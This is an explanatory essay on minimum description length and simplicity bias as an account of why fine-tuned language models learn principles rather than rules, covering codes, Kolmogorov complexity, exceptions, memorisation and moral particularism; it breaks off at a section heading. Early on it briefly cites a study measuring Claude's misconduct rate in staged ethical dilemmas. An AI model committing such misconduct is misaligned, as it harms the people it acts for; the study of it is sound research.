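# Compression and simplicity bias as an explanation of why models generalise from principles

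## The question, and how a description of data is measured in bits

Developers teach an AI language model to behave well largely by example. They train it on requests paired with answers they approve of until its own answers resemble those. No set of examples covers every request the model will later receive, so its behaviour on new requests depends on what it learned from the examples. Researchers call this generalisation, and the compression explanation is one account of why it sometimes goes well. According to this account, a few general principles describe a body of good answers more briefly than a long list of separate rules, training favours brief descriptions, and a model that has learned the principles then applies them in situations it was not trained on.

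A model trained on several thousand approved answers to requests for personal information could learn three different things from them. It could memorise each answer in a way that does not help with new cases. It could learn rules, which state what to do in a specified kind of case without giving a reason ("give account details to the account holder"). It would also have to learn the exceptions separately, meaning the cases in which a rule gives the wrong answer. Or it could learn a principle, such as "personal information should go only where the person it concerns would want it to go", from which the rule and most of its exceptions follow. All three reproduce the training answers, but they can lead to different answers to a new request. In its work on a method named model spec midtraining, Anthropic describes this problem as demonstrations that underspecify the intended generalisation.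 Which of the three does training select, and why?

The question became practical when *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in staged ethical dilemmas. Training on approved actions alone lowered the model's misconduct rate from 22% to 15%, while training on answers that more often gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

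### Training, and two sorts of new case

A language model is a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The model predicts the next token of some training text, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction missed. The training program uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

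Developers usually do this in stages. Pretraining on an enormous amount of general text gives the model expectations about nearly everything people write about, including how an AI system is likely to behave. These expectations are its pretraining prior. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen material, such as the approved answers above. Because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has this prior, the prior makes a large difference when counting bits.

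Suppose the approved answers all concern bank customers who write in English through a chat window. If another customer uses the same window to ask about a different account, that is a new case of the same kind, and a statistician would treat it as one more draw from the distribution that produced the training data. A request from software that claims to act for a customer is out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from anything seen in training. Good results on new cases of the familiar kind show that the model has done more than memorise. They are little evidence of how it will handle the software's request, because a rule about people in chat windows and a principle about personal information can give the same answer in every familiar case.

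### Four premises

The compression explanation consists of four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

1. **Principles are shorter.** A general principle, together with whatever it fails to cover, takes fewer bits to state than a set of rules with their exceptions.
2. **Training favours the shorter.** Among the functions that fit the training data, gradient descent tends to arrive at one with a short description. This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency of a learning method to choose simpler functions among those that fit.
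3. **The shorter generalises as intended.** The function with the short description gives the answers the developers wanted in new cases, including cases out of distribution.
4. **Stated reasons make the principle cheaper.** A rationale, meaning text in the training data that says why an answer or action is right, lowers the number of bits a model needs in order to pick up the principle.

Whether principles give a shorter description of the data can be calculated, and the answer can differ between datasets. The claim about training concerns a particular algorithm, so only experiments and analysis of that algorithm can settle it. The claim about intended generalisation is the easiest to take for granted. If every approved request in training happened to be polite, a model that learned to approve polite requests would have found a very short description of the data, but it would not generalise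 as intended. A feature like politeness, which is simple and predictive in training but useless when conditions change, is called a shortcut.

The explanation relies mostly on the claim about stated reasons to account for the difference between 15% and 3%. Without that claim, it might predict that models learn principles from examples, but it would not predict that a model trained on actions with reasons does better than one trained on the same actions alone.

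Each premise turns on the word "shorter", so everything depends on how one measures a description.

### A prediction is a code

Suppose an assistant can respond to a request with "yes", "no" or "ask a colleague", and a clerk wants to record a long run of its responses in binary digits. The clerk could write "yes" as 0, "no" as 10 and "ask a colleague" as 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split the record into codewords without separators. This requirement limits the number of short codewords. Once "yes" is 0, every other codeword must begin with 1, which rules out half of all possible binary sequences. In general, a codeword of length L uses up a share 2^−L of the possible sequences, and the shares cannot add up to more than one.

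Probabilities obey the same constraint, which links prediction to compression. For any probability distribution there is a code that uses −log2 p bits for an outcome of probability p (rounded up to a whole bit), and for any such code there is a matching distribution. Grünwald calls this the most important observation of the subject in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. The code above matches a distribution that gives "yes" a probability of one half and each of the others a quarter.

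If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, recording that answer takes −log2 p bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. The sum over all the training answers is the length, apart from at most one extra bit, of a message that would convey those answers to somebody who already had the model. As Blier and Ollivier point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), this sum is also the usual training loss, the cross-entropy, so lowering the loss shortens the message. Software often reports loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm; dividing by 0.693 gives bits.

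A receiver who doesn't already have the model cannot decode the data, so the sender must send the model too.

### The two-part code

Jorma Rissanen built a method of statistical inference on this observation in a series of papers that began in 1978. The method is minimum description length, or MDL: of the models on offer, prefer the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. In its earliest form the description has two parts, and the quantity to minimise is

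L(M) + L(D|M).

L(M), the model cost, is the number of bits needed to state the model, rule or principle. L(D|M), the residual cost, is the number of bits still needed to describe the data D once the receiver knows the model M. A description made of these two parts is called a two-part code.

Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but misses most of the points, so the sender must also describe each error. For any n points, a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them and needs no corrections, but its coefficients take as many bits as the data. The curve and its corrections together usually take the fewest bits when the curve is moderately complex and its errors are moderate.

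Rissanen concluded that noise depends on the model and is not a property of the world. Noise is whatever a given model leaves for the residual part of the description, and a different model might leave much less. Exceptions also depend on the model, since a case that one rule has to list separately may follow from a principle without requiring extra bits.

Chris Wallace and David Boulton treated inference as message-writing before Rissanen did, publishing a closely related method, minimum message length, in 1968. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents modern MDL as an extension of both Bayesian and penalised-likelihood statistics that readers can learn without reference to data compression. The older two-part form is still the most useful for the present question, because it counts the bits needed to state a principle separately from the bits needed to correct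 its errors.

The compression explanation also has a gap. The ordinary training loss is L(D|M) alone, with no term for L(M), so it does not explicitly favour models with short descriptions. A statistician may choose to use MDL when picking among models. The premise about training is that gradient descent behaves as though it used MDL too, but this does not follow from the definition of the loss.

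### Sixteen labels by hand

For example, the bank's assistant receives sixteen requests for account details. A clerk has noted whether each request comes from the account holder, whether it is urgent, whether it is polite, and whether it is in English. These four yes/no facts can combine in sixteen ways, and each combination occurs once. The receiver has the clerk's notes, and the sender wants to tell the receiver whether the approved answer to each request was "yes" or "no".

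They agree on a code beforehand. If the message starts with 0, the sixteen answers follow, one bit each, for a total of 17 bits. If it starts with 1, a rule follows. Two bits identify one of the four facts, and a third shows whether the answer matches that fact or its opposite. The next bit shows whether the rule has an exception. If it does, four bits give the exception's position among the sixteen answers, and one more bit shows whether there is another exception.

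Suppose the approved answer is "yes" exactly when the account holder is asking. The rule message takes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 bits. Four of those are model cost, and the last, which reports that there are no exceptions, is residual cost. The list has a model cost of one bit and a residual cost of sixteen. Each exception adds five bits to the rule message and nothing to the list:

| Description | No exceptions | One | Two | Three |
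|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 17 bits | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Rule plus exceptions | 5 bits | 10 | 15 | 20 |

With two exceptions the rule is still worth stating. With three, it is cheaper to give up and list the answers.

Very few patterns of answers compress under this code. Of the 65,536 ways to answer sixteen yes/no questions, only 1,096, fewer than 2%, are within two exceptions of one of the eight available rules. Grünwald uses a counting argument to show that a similar limit applies to any code fixed in advance. At most a fraction 2^−k of all binary sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. A short description, found with a code chosen before anyone saw the data, is therefore good evidence that the data contain a real regularity.

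The length of a rule's description depends heavily on which code was chosen before anyone saw the data. Here the code has a three-bit name for the rule about account holders because the clerk happened to note who was asking. With other notes and another code, the same rule could take far more bits.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Allowing every description a computer could follow makes the choice of code less arbitrary. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that outputs x and then halts.

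Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. Its description length falls between the other two, at roughly 7,200 bits, because each digit takes an average of 0.72 bits to encode.

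The choice of language matters only up to a constant. For two general-purpose languages A and B, the complexities differ by at most some number C that depends on the languages and not on x:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C.

This is because a program in one language will run in the other with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed length. For a very long x, this constant is negligible. For sixteen labels, or a few thousand fine-tuning examples, it may not be, so the choice of language can decide which description is shortest. The discussion of whether short descriptions predict new cases covers how much this harms the explanation. No program can compute K(x) for every x, and more data does not remove this second limitation. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted codes whose lengths can be computed.

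*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also sets out the conditional version, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. This version suits fine-tuning. A principle about privacy might take many pages to spell out for a blank machine, but a short pointer to the right idea might be enough for a model already trained on many arguments about privacy.

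### Why counting parameters fails

The obvious way to describe a neural network is to write down its weights. Software commonly stores a weight in 32 bits, so describing a network with a million weights would take 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier compare this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Someone who knows nothing about the pictures can list all their labels in 166,000 bits. By this measure, the network's description is about 200 times longer than the list it was supposed to shorten, and deep learning looks like memorisation.

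Counting parameters is the wrong way to measure a model's complexity, and this was true well before deep learning. Grünwald describes two models from psychophysics that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it seems, one due to Stevens (y = ax^b plus noise) and one due to Fechner (y = a ln(x + b) plus noise). Each has two adjustable parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model fitted better 67% of the time, even though the data came from Fechner's. Stevens' model can fit more patterns, and in that sense it is more complex, with the same number of parameters.

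In a large network, the error is mostly in the opposite direction. Many settings of the weights give nearly the same predictions, and a sender who cares only about the predictions can transmit any one of them, to low precision. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes this exact for a class of two-part codes. In these codes, a solution takes fewer bits to state when a larger share of the weight space behaves almost identically to it, because the code only has to specify some point in that region. The learning coefficient, which describes how that share shrinks as the required match gets closer, replaces the parameter count used in classical formulas.

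### The prequential code

A prequential code (from "predictive" and "sequential") describes the data without stating the weights. In 1984, Philip Dawid proposed judging statistical methods by their successive predictions, and Rissanen brought the idea into MDL the same year.

A sender and a receiver both have the inputs, for instance a stack of images. Only the sender has the labels. Both hold identical copies of an untrained network, and they have agreed on the training procedure down to the random seed. The sender encodes the first label with the probabilities that the network currently assigns, at a cost of −log2 p bits. The receiver, whose network assigns the same probabilities, decodes it. Both then train on that example, which leaves them with identical, slightly better networks, and they go on to the second label. When the last label has arrived the receiver can train on the full set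 and obtain the finished network, though nobody has sent a single weight. The total length is

L = Σ −log2 p(label i | input i, network trained on examples 1 to i − 1).

The sixteen bank requests show how this relates to the two-part code. The learner starts with equal trust in each of the eight rules. In the first request all four facts are true, so four rules predict "yes" and four predict "no", and the label takes 1 bit to send. The label is "yes", which eliminates four rules. If the next request comes from the account holder and is urgent, but is neither polite nor in English, the remaining four rules split evenly and the label takes another bit. A third request, from the account holder but not urgent, separates the last two rules and takes one more bit. The remaining thirteen labels need no bits, because the learner can already predict them. Sending the labels while the learner works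 out the rule therefore takes three bits in total, the same number the two-part code used to name the rule, even though the sender never names it here.

With a real network, the number of bits needed for each new example falls gradually instead of dropping straight to zero. The total is the area under a curve that plots the loss on each example before the network has trained on it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) relates this to the learning curve, which plots quality against the number of training examples. If two networks reach the same final accuracy, the one that improves earlier has the shorter code.

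That difference can separate models that an ordinary test cannot. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, laid three handwritten digits over one another in red, green and blue, and made the red digit the correct label. They trained some networks on only the red channel of 100,000 such images, and others on one or both of the irrelevant channels as well. Accuracy on held-out images did not clearly favour any of them. The prequential code was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter for the red-only network, and most of this gap arose within the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning which digit determined the label. In this experiment, though, the researchers chose between the networks by comparing code lengths, and gradient descent played no part in that choice.

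### What Blier and Ollivier found

Blier and Ollivier applied several codes to the labels of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Without any model, the labels take 60,000 × log2 10 bits, or 199 kilobits.

| Code for the MNIST labels | Length in kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 | 10% |
| Two-part, weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% |
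| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% |

The figures for the two-part codes cover only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. The variational code, until then the usual tool for such estimates, sends each weight to a limited, adjustable precision. The prequential code, with an eight-layer convolutional network, took 4.10 kilobits for the full message, 2.1% of the uniform code's length, or about 0.07 bits per label compared with 3.3. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the best network reduced the code length from 166 kilobits to 45.3.

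The result settled the worry that networks with so many weights could not be compressing anything. Bornschein and colleagues have since cut the MNIST figure to about 3.0 kilobits, mainly through better ways of training on a growing sequence of examples.

Blier and Ollivier also looked at the opposite case, in which image labels are assigned at random. A network can fit such labels perfectly in training, which had led many people to doubt that fit to the training data means much. By the counting argument above, random labels have no short description under any code, so a network that reproduces them only stores the list in its weights. When Blier and Ollivier trained a small network on random MNIST labels with the variational code, the total description length settled at that of the uniform code and the weights held no information.

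### What the prequential code leaves out

The procedure does have a model cost in the two-part sense, but it covers only what sender and receiver agree on beforehand. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) includes the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings in this cost, and suggests the length of the program's source code, including supporting libraries, as an upper limit. Researchers usually ignore the cost when they compare methods that differ by a few lines. Ignoring it is harder to justify when the shared starting point is a pretrained language model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, set up fine-tuning this way, with both parties starting from identical copies of the initial model. The code length then excludes what the model learned in pretraining and measures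 only what fine-tuning has to add. That is the right quantity for studying why a few thousand examples can change a model's conduct so broadly, but it also means that a description length is always relative to a particular initial model.

It is harder to say how much of the total should be attributed to the model. Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the number of bits the finished network would need to encode the same labels. The remainder is the number of extra bits needed because the model was not known from the start. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For years this was only a rule of thumb, because every bit in a prequential message encodes a label and none encodes a weight. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly justifies it by proving that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly,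 the expected difference is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights.

Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the bits that the finished model would need for an equal number of fresh cases of the same kind. The two methods give different results when a model memorises. Suppose a network has memorised a thousand random yes/no labels. It needs almost no bits to reproduce them, so subtracting the training loss leaves about 1,000 bits in the model. It predicts fresh random labels no better than chance, so if it gives each answer a probability of about one half, subtracting the test loss leaves about zero. A claim that a model has "learned few bits" can therefore mean that its weights have stored little in total, or only that they have stored little that is useful on new cases.

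The prequential code has another weakness at large scale because it has to encode the exact training data, including their unpredictable parts. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, trained language and image models with 100 million weights on two billion tokens each and found that the prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. In their alternative, the model being described, called the student, generates candidate training samples from its own predictions. A teacher model trained on real data picks one, and the message records only which one it picked. When the student and teacher agree, the choice takes almost no bits to record, so the message's length over a whole run is roughly the accumulated disagreement between them.

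Qiu and colleagues used this code to compare models of different sizes at equal loss. The number of bits needed to reach a given loss fell while the number of weights grew a hundredfold. On this evidence, parameter count not only overstates how many bits a model needs but can also rank two models in the wrong order. Part of the larger models' advantage comes from using more computation for encoding and decoding, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, and smaller models might compress further with the same computation. The code also counts the bits for everything the student learned, including what it later forgot, so the shortest description of the final model could be smaller still.

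## When one principle is shorter than many rules with exceptions

In the example of the sixteen bank requests, the rule stopped being worth stating at its third exception. A rule that covers more data can have many more exceptions and still be worth stating. How long can a principle be and still be shorter than such a rule with its exceptions?

Suppose the bank's assistant has received 1,000 requests, and the rule "give account details to the account holder" produces the approved answer to 950 of them. The rule gives the wrong answer to the other 50. A daughter with power of attorney should get the details although the account is not hers, and an account holder who is clearly repeating a fraudster's instructions should not.

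A receiver who knows the rule still has to learn which fifty cases break it. There are about 10^85 ways to choose fifty cases from a thousand, a number that mathematicians write as C(1000, 50), and picking out one of them takes log2 C(1000, 50), or about 282 bits. That is 5.6 bits per exception. Naming each position separately would take about 10 bits apiece, but it would also convey an order that the receiver doesn't need. (Another 10 bits would say that there are fifty exceptions and not some other number. The sums below leave this out.)

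If the rule takes 100 bits to state and its exceptions take 282 bits to list, the whole description takes 382 bits, compared with 1,000 for a plain list of yes/no answers. A principle that gives the right answer in all 1,000 cases has no exceptions to list, so it shortens the description only if it can be stated in fewer than 382 bits.

Stored as plain text at 8 bits a character, the rule takes 336 bits. The principle "personal information should go only where the person it concerns would want it to go" takes 672. The extra 336 bits are more than the fifty exceptions take up, and the principle becomes the shorter description only from the sixty-fourth exception. Counting characters is a crude encoding, and it understates the information both sentences require, because a receiver must already know what an account is or how to tell what somebody would want. But the example shows that a principle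 can be correct in every case and still be longer than a rule with its exceptions.

### Where the principle overtakes the rule

The 282 bits cover a fixed set of a thousand cases. If exceptions keep turning up at the same rate, one case in twenty, the number of bits needed in addition to the rule keeps growing. A case that follows the rule takes −log2 0.95 = 0.074 bits and an exception takes −log2 0.05 = 4.32 bits, an average of 0.286 bits per case.

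Write M for the model cost of a description and r for its residual cost per case. After N cases the total is M + rN. A principle with a higher model cost and a lower residual cost draws level with the rule when the two totals are equal:

N* = (M_principle − M_rule) / (r_rule − r_principle).

Suppose the rule takes 100 bits, plus 0.286 bits per case to encode its exceptions. The principle takes 2,000 bits, a more realistic allowance for everything a receiver would need to apply it, plus 0.05 bits per case, which corresponds to about one exception in 180. The two descriptions are then equally long at N* = 1,900 / 0.236, or just over 8,000 cases.

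| Cases | Plain list | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 129 | 2,005 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 386 | 2,050 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,388 | 2,400 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,820 | 3,000 |

The plain list is shortest for up to about 140 cases, the rule from there to about 8,000, and the principle beyond that. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the same sum to predict which features of the data a learner will rely on as its training set grows. They also tested this prediction on neural networks. On their account, memorisation is the rational choice when there are so few cases that any structured model would add more length than it saves.

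The crossover depends heavily on how often the rule has exceptions. If they occur in one case out of a hundred instead of one in twenty, the rule leaves only 0.081 bits per case to encode, and the principle needs about 62,000 cases to become the shorter description. If they occur in one case out of five, it needs about 2,800. A developer who wants the principle to be shorter should therefore look for data in which the simple rule often fails. Marty and colleagues similarly note that more diverse training environments can make the crossover happen earlier.

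The number of bits needed to encode the principle matters just as much, and pretraining can lower it, as Marty and colleagues also suggest. If a pretrained model needed 500 bits instead of 2,000, the crossover would fall to about 1,700 cases.

These figures are for yes/no answers, where a perfect prediction can save at most one bit. Language models learn from written answers that run to hundreds of tokens, so a principle can save more bits per answer. If it saved 10 bits on each one, it would offset an extra 1,900 bits after 190 examples. Nobody has measured these quantities for a body of approved answers, so we can use the formula to identify which quantities matter, but not to determine whether a given dataset is past the crossover.

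### Exceptions that do not recur

Suppose instead that the bank has 1,000 accounts, and the holders of fifty have left standing instructions to give the details to a spouse. Listing those fifty accounts takes 282 bits, which brings the total for the rule and its list to 382 bits. That total stays the same however many requests arrive, because the list already covers every exception. A principle that takes 2,000 bits to state is always longer, and if it also leaves 0.05 bits per request to be specified, the gap grows with each request.

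N in the formula must therefore count only cases that could bring a new exception, not repeats of old cases. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses this difference to define memorisation as a description whose length grows with the size of the dataset rather than with the complexity of the regularities behind it. A fixed list of exceptions is short because no new ones are added, but it is useless for the thousand-and-first account, whose holder may or may not have left instructions.

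English speakers can form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but they have to memorise "went" as the past tense of "go", so they need both the rule and a list of exceptions. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built a mathematical model to study whether a single network can hold both. A fixed rule labels most of the training cases, the rest are labelled at random, and the learner isn't told which are which. They then score the learner on applying the rule to new cases and on recalling the random labels.

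Learners with enough spare capacity could both learn the rule and memorise the facts. But for many of the learners that Farné and colleagues analysed, the penalty on large weights that gave the best performance on the rule made recall of the facts worse. In an experiment with photographs, deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off.

The exceptions take about 282 bits of the two-part code whether they are stored in the model or left in the residual part. A short description of the data can thus include both a principle and a good deal of memorised material, so finding that a model has memorised some cases is not evidence that it lacks the principle.

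### Principles that predict too little

The principle "Do whatever is appropriate" is very short and has no exceptions, but it compresses nothing because it is compatible with every pattern of answers. A receiver who knows it still needs one bit for each yes/no case.

Most vague principles do a little better than that. Suppose "be considerate" takes 50 bits to state and lets a receiver guess the approved answer 63% of the time. Each case then needs another 0.95 bits, so the total for 1,000 cases is 50 + 950 = 1,000 bits, the same as the plain list. Adding clauses about what consideration requires of banks, doctors and so on can sharpen the principle, but the bits needed to state those clauses also count toward the total.

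The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a related distinction between two jobs a moral principle can do. A standard explains why actions are right or wrong, and a guide helps somebody decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" is a good standard of success on the stock market, but it doesn't help anyone choose today's trades. Similarly, the utilitarian principle of maximising happiness is a standard that can be stated in a few words, but predicting its verdicts takes an enormous amount of information about consequences. A principle reduces the extra information needed to specify the verdicts only if the receiver can use it to work them out.

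### How many exceptions a rule can tolerate

Linguists have a formula for when a rule is worth having, which at first glance answers the same question. According to Charles Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, a rule that could apply to N items is productive, meaning that learners extend it to new items, if and only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions. The limit is 4 exceptions for 10 items, 21 for 100 and 144 for 1,000. The permitted share of exceptions falls as the set grows, so a small vocabulary makes a rule easier to learn.

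Yang derives the threshold from processing time rather than bits. In the model, a speaker without a rule stores all N past tenses separately, in a list ordered by frequency, and searches from the top. The i-th word takes i steps to reach. By Zipf's law its frequency is proportional to 1/i, so every rank contributes equally to the average search, which takes about N / ln N steps. A speaker with a rule must first check the list of exceptions, so with e exceptions every regular word waits e steps. Once e reaches about N / ln N, the rule saves no time.

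Counting bits gives a different threshold from Yang's. For 1,000 yes/no cases, a 100-bit rule and its exceptions take fewer bits than a plain list until there are a little over 300 exceptions, about twice what Yang allows. The gap widens when each item has its own complicated answer. If every past tense took 10 bits to spell out, a rule with 900 exceptions out of 1,000 would still shorten the description, because it would save most of the bits for the hundred words that follow it. But the rule would be a bad guess for a new word, since it fails for nine words in ten. The compression explanation therefore needs principles that both shorten the description and predict new cases well.

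The threshold seems to predict children's behaviour better than adults'. In a corpus of speech to children, 127 of the 1,022 English past-tense verbs are irregular, which is under the limit of 147, and children do extend "-ed" to new verbs. Only three of the eight verbs that end in "-ing" follow the pattern of "sing" and "sang", and children hardly ever extend it. In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport taught fifteen children a miniature language with nine nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. Children who had met four exceptions put the regular plural on 91.7% of new nouns, compared with 16.9% for those who had met six. For adults the figures were 65.0% and 51.7%, a much smaller difference.

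The formula is better supported than its derivation. The derivation replaces a sum called the harmonic number with ln N, which is a good approximation only when N is large. For nine nouns, the exact sum gives a limit of three exceptions and the approximation gives four, and the children behaved as if the limit were four. In another experiment, infants learned a word order when 11 of 16 sentences followed it but not when 10 did, as the formula predicts. Yet the experimenters had presented all the sentences equally often, which violates the derivation's assumption that frequencies follow Zipf's law. Yang admits that it is unclear why the formula works as well as it does.

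The Tolerance Principle didn't hold for BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much language as a child receives. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained many copies of the model on artificial sentences with varying shares of exceptions. Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions rose, with no significant drop at the principle's threshold of N / ln N exceptions, where N is the number of distinct items the rule could apply to. Repetition also affected accuracy, although the formula ignores it. Ten passes over 4,000 sentences gave about the same accuracy as four passes over 10,000.

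An ideal compressor would not have behaved like this either. In one experiment, the rule was that a string of digits begins with 1. As long as most training strings obey that rule, the shortest code assigns a higher probability to the rule-following version of any new string, so a learner using that code would always have preferred that version. The tolerance principle is a theory of how children form rules, and Friedman and colleagues give good reason not to apply its numbers to neural networks.

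### Rare cases that a learner has to store

The discussion so far has treated exceptions as added length that a better principle might remove. But Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that in many real datasets an accurate learner has to store some cases individually, even cases that look like mistakes.

Natural data usually contain a few common kinds of case and very many rare ones, known as the long tail. In a training set of n examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. If such an example comes from a kind that makes up about 1/n of all cases, the learner will probably encounter that kind again, and storing the answer will help. If the example is an outlier that never recurs, storing it won't help. The learner cannot tell the two apart from one example, so it has to store the outliers in order to store the useful examples.

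Feldman defines memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model trained on it predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. This is broader than the sense used so far, since a label memorised this way can help with new cases of the same rare kind.

A learner that doesn't store individual examples can make many more errors. With 50,000 possible kinds of case whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its expected error, and a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. For a problem with ten equally common answers, the best possible error rate in this setting is about 15%. Donoway and colleagues point out that structure learned from rare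 inputs contributes little to expected generalisation. This is true of each rare kind separately, but there are so many rare kinds that together they matter.

Feldman's argument applies only when the learner cannot predict the label of a rare case from the rest of the data, and a good principle would make that prediction possible. If the principle about personal information gives the right answer for the first request from a court-appointed guardian, the learner does not need to store that case. The argument therefore limits what principles can do only in the part of the data that no available principle explains. That part may be considerable for photographs of birds, but nobody knows how large it is for approved answers to ethical questions. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results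 carry over even to typical datasets.

Memorising rare cases may also help a learner beyond those cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a learner can handle new combinations of rare cases by drawing on what it has memorised about each.

### Whether morality has a pattern

Some philosophers think no set of principles captures morality. If they are right, the first premise seems to fail for moral data, because the exceptions would be endless and no principle would remove them.

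The view is called moral particularism, and Jonathan Dancy has done the most to develop it. The main argument for it starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it. That fact may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive, and it may be an especially good reason if the mood is too sombre.

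Holism rules out the shortest kind of moral theory, in which each fact has a fixed weight. Such a theory would need only twenty weights to describe how twenty yes/no facts combine. Under holism, the effect of each fact can depend on all the others, so a description might have to give a verdict for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations.

Such a table exists in principle. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so a complete non-moral description of a situation fixes the moral verdict. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides agree the resulting table is not a moral principle. The table, which this report calls the plain list, is "massively disjunctive", includes irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

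Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with the way information changes moral judgements. We think somebody was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we hear that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result. People learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of such cases, and then apply it to cases they have never met. They argue that right actions must therefore share a pattern that a learner can pick up, because otherwise no finite number of examples could teach anybody the word.

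The argument is hard to resist in this modest form, though some have tried. It is an argument against the particularist claim that right actions have no natural "shape", meaning no common feature that can be described without moral words. *Shapelessness and predication* defends that claim against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but argues only that their objection is less compelling than it first appears.

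Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge reliably in new circumstances, and that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons and a finite number of other facts can strengthen or cancel them in regular ways. Critics reply that this credits wise people with too much ability. Perhaps moral skill covers a wide range of situations but fails in utterly novel ones. That would be a difficulty for the compression explanation, which is meant to account for success in novel situations.

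### How long the pattern might be

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there is a pattern, it may not be short. People can learn to recognise faces from examples, so this ability depends on some pattern, but nobody can write that pattern down in a paragraph. If the moral pattern took 100,000 bits instead of 2,000, and everything else in the earlier calculation stayed the same, it would give a shorter total description than the simple rule only after about 420,000 cases. With a few thousand cases, the simple rule would still give the shorter description, even though the pattern was real and learnable.

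Holism also doesn't show that the pattern needs a long description. Suppose an action is right exactly when an odd number of the twenty facts hold. This is an extreme form of holism, because changing any one fact reverses the verdict, and whether that fact counts for or against the action depends on all the others. Yet one short sentence describes the verdicts for all 1,048,576 combinations of facts. McKeever and Ridge give a more serious example from Kant. As they read him, the fact that an action would make somebody happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise doesn't count at all. A single general principle therefore determines when that fact has moral weight.

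Richard Holton has set out the version of particularism that most threatens the first premise. On this version, each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Even if each principle were short, their total length would still grow without limit as new kinds of case arrived.

Other versions of particularism threaten it much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version may be the claim that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles, which are "at best crutches". This claim is about how a good judge thinks, and it could be true even if a short description matched all of the judge's verdicts.

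The first premise is about training data, not morality as a whole. Developers choose which requests to include and which answers to approve. If they write every answer by consulting the same few principles, those principles will predict the answers well, whatever the truth about ethics. If they collect answers from hundreds of people who disagree and never had to explain their reasoning, encoding those answers will take many additional bits even given the best principle.

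## Whether gradient descent prefers short descriptions

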